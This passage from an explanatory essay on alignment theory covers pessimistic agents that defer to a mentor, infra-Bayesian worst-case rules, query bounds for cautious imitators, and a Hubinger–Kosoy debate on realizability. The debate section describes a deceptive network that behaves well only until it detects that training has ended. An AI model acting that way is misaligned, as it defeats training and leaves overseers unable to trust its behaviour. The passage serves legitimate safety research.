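The proof uses the same kind of twin as the dogmatic prior. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish μ_E from μ, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E. If β is close enough to 1, the twin remains among the models that the agent considers, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. A disaster that the evidence could not rule out trapped Leike and Hutter's agent in a bad policy with nobody to ask. Here, such a disaster prevents the agent from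 causing a real one, and the mentor shows it which alternatives are worth taking.

Nobody has to define the bad event in advance, as long as the class contains a model that detects it. But the formula requires strong pessimism. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, β must be at least 0.99999 to keep the probability of failure below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for an initial period. This can considerably raise the weight of the true environment, but it does not raise c_E, because the mentor's experience does not distinguish μ from its twin either.

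Pessimism does not make the agent imitate its mentor exactly. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads pays 1 and tails pays 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

The theorem assumes that the true environment is in the class. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption harmless by including every environment that a program can approximate, but then nobody can compute the agent's beliefs. They also don't bound how much reward the agent loses in finite time. No regret bound is possible in general environments, because one wrong action may lead to a state the agent can't return from.

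### The worst-case rule with twin features

Infra-Bayesian agents also plan for the worst case, within each hypothesis. In Example A, suppose the agent knows only that the true weights lie on the line between (1,0) and (0,1). The table gives the risk in deployment for four predictors. The last is the predictor that gradient descent returns when x_2 is multiplied by 10 before training, with its weights expressed in the original units.

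| Predictor | Truth is (1,0) | Truth is (1/2, 1/2) | Truth is (0,1) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1/101, 100/101) | 1.96 | 0.48 | 0.0002 | 1.96 |

The worst-case rule chooses (1/2, 1/2), which caps the risk at 1/2, whereas choosing either end could give a risk of 2. No algorithm can guarantee a risk below 1/2, so the rule limits the selection loss but cannot remove it. Arbitrary choices such as units do not affect the rule's answer, because it depends only on which weights the agent considers possible.

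The cap comes entirely from the agent's assumption about which points are possible, because every point on the line fits the training data equally well. If the agent considers a longer stretch of the line possible, from (3,−2) to (0,1), the best cap rises from 1/2 to 4.5. If it considers the whole line possible, no predictor has a cap.

Letting the model refer cases to a person reduces the loss further. The predictor (1/2, 1/2) differs from the rules at the two ends by |x_1 − x_2|/2, so its worst-case squared error on a given input is (x_1 − x_2)²/4. Suppose the features are normally distributed and the model refers a case whenever this error exceeds 1/2. It then refers about 32% of cases, and the cases it keeps contribute about 0.10 to the risk, compared with 0.50 if it kept every case. If each referral counts as a squared error of 1/2, the total loss is about 0.26.

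Worst-case planning can also do harm. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which an extreme version that always planned for the worst possible outcome hurt more than it helped. Cohen and Hutter's parameter β can avoid this by letting the agent ignore models that have become improbable. Ignoring improbable models would not help in Example A, because training leaves all the weights on the line as probable as they were at the start.

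### How many questions would a cautious learner ask?

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post by Michael Cohen, applied the same approach to a system that imitates a person. The system asks the person for help when its plausible models make different predictions about what the person would do.

A commenter pointed out that the number of questions could be very large. Suppose there are N hypotheses about the person, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the false hypotheses imply the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis conflicts with the right action. All the decisions look alike, so the system has to ask every time. The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

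A reply sketched a rule that requires fewer questions, for deterministic hypotheses and two possible actions. It assumes that the harmful hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true one has a weight of at least δ. If the hypotheses favoring one action outweigh those favoring the other by more than ε, the system acts without asking, because the harmful hypotheses could not have changed which side is heavier. It also acts without asking if all the hypotheses that still fit the data agree. While much more than ε of the prior weight remains, each question eliminates about half of it. After that, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis. The total number of questions is on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

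If ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.0001, the two terms are about 10 each. The commenter accepted the argument but thought ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method useless. The number of questions therefore depends less on how improbable the truth is than on how its probability compares with that of hypotheses that behave well until a critical moment.

### Hubinger and Kosoy on realizability

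Cohen's post also led to an exchange between Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and Vanessa Kosoy about the obstacles to applying such results to neural networks. Hubinger doubted that the Bayesian setting was the right model. Cohen's learner keeps many hypotheses and acts only when they agree, so the true one can always block a harmful action, whereas gradient descent returns a single network. A correct model in the class is little help if the search first finds another that behaves identically in training. Hubinger was most concerned about a network that pursues a different goal and behaves well only until it detects that training is over.

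Cohen's comments show how much a learner can lose by relying on one hypothesis at a time. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the error bound grows with log(1/w) for a Bayesian mixture, but with 1/w for a learner that always uses its most probable hypothesis. When w is 1/1,000, the mixture loses at most 10 bits, while the other learner could make almost 1,000 errors, one for each false hypothesis it has to discard.

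Kosoy suggested that training from many random starting points might supply the missing population of hypotheses. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process are likely to be highly correlated. The 100 BERT runs support this reply, since they gave nearly identical wrong answers on passive sentences. Requiring the runs to agree would not have caught those errors.

Kosoy also proposed training a predictor on many artificial environments, drawn at random from a broad prior, and rewarding it for declining to answer when it is unsure. If the real world is like another draw from the same prior, the predictor can't tell deployment from training, so its record in training is good evidence of how it will perform in deployment. Hubinger thought this unachievable for any competitive system, because the system would need access to real text, which would reveal the date and many other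 clues about whether training was over. Kosoy answered that the weak point was then the realizability assumption, which Cohen's result also needs, and not the difference between Bayesian learning and deep learning.

Hubinger and Kosoy disagreed partly because they defined realizability differently. Hubinger took it to mean that the true model has some positive prior weight, which does not prevent training from returning a deceptive model with a higher prior weight. Kosoy meant that the guarantees scale with the prior weight of the truth, as if the real environment had been drawn from the prior. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty lay in realizability under Kosoy's definition, but seriously questioned whether the assumption would hold in practice.

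A short calculation connects the two meanings. Suppose a predictor fails with probability r, averaged over environments drawn from the prior, and the real environment has prior weight w. By the earlier bound for overlapping distributions, with the prior as P, the real environment as Q and C = 1/w, the predictor fails in the real environment with probability at most r/w. If r is one in a million and w is one in a thousand, that probability is at most 0.1%. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, no feasible amount of testing could make r small enough to bring the bound below 1.

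Kosoy is therefore right that, in principle, realizability closes the gap between training and deployment. But Hubinger's objection still matters, because a positive prior weight w is useful only if it isn't tiny. When w is tiny, a model can do well in almost every training environment and fail in the real one, even though the class contains the truth.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Kosoy regards non-realizability as unavoidable, for reasons unrelated to neural networks. An agent can use only hypotheses that it has the resources to compute, so a Bayesian agent is certain that the world is easy to compute. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* quotes Kosoy calling this a "dogmatic belief". A commenter there adds that people build learning systems because they do not know, or cannot write down, most of what the system needs, so they cannot build an exact description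 of the universe into its hypotheses.

Cohen's post disputes the part of this case about self-reference. An imitator can be larger than the person it imitates, so it doesn't face the problem of containing a model of itself. Even an agent that models the whole world could use a model of everything outside its own computer, on the condition that the computer keeps working. As long as it does, that model makes the same predictions as a complete one. This answers the objection about self-reference, but the outside world may still be too complicated to compute.

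Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are supposed to avoid the problem by describing only part of the world. Some readers who accept Kosoy's criticism of Bayesianism doubt that this works, because a hypothesis informative enough to support good decisions may need almost as much detail as a full description. They also suspect that planning for the worst case makes the agent needlessly cautious. In Example A, "the weights lie between (1,0) and (0,1)" is a useful partial hypothesis, while "the weights lie somewhere on the line" is safer to assume but gives no guarantee. Optimists reply that the world has many regularities that hold at a large scale whatever happens at a small one. For example, people can predict where a thrown ball will land without tracking its atoms. The theorems don't establish whether there are enough such regularities for an agent to rely on, which is an empirical question.

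Misspecification does the most damage when the environment responds to the learner. Text generation is a mild case, in which a model's own mistakes become part of its input. The problem is harder when the environment contains other agents. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that if one agent has a perfect model of another, the second cannot have a perfect model of the first, because it would then have a perfect model of itself. The same limit applies to an agent that plans changes to its own program.

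Suppose an agent repeatedly guesses whether an opponent will show heads or tails. It assumes that the opponent's choices are flips of a coin with an unknown bias, predicts with Laplace's rule, and guesses the more likely side, or heads if they tie. The opponent knows how the agent guesses and always shows the opposite side, so the choices alternate between tails and heads. The agent loses every round, even though its log loss stays close to that of the best coin in its class, as the mixture bound guarantees.

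A better way to select among the coins would not help, because the opponent would respond to whichever guess the new method produced. The sceptic's conclusion fails here because the loss comes from the assumption common to all the hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could leave the opponent's behaviour open and specify only that the opponent cannot foresee the agent's own coin flips. Under that hypothesis, an agent following the worst-case rule chooses each guess by flipping a fair coin, and wins half the rounds on average against any such opponent.
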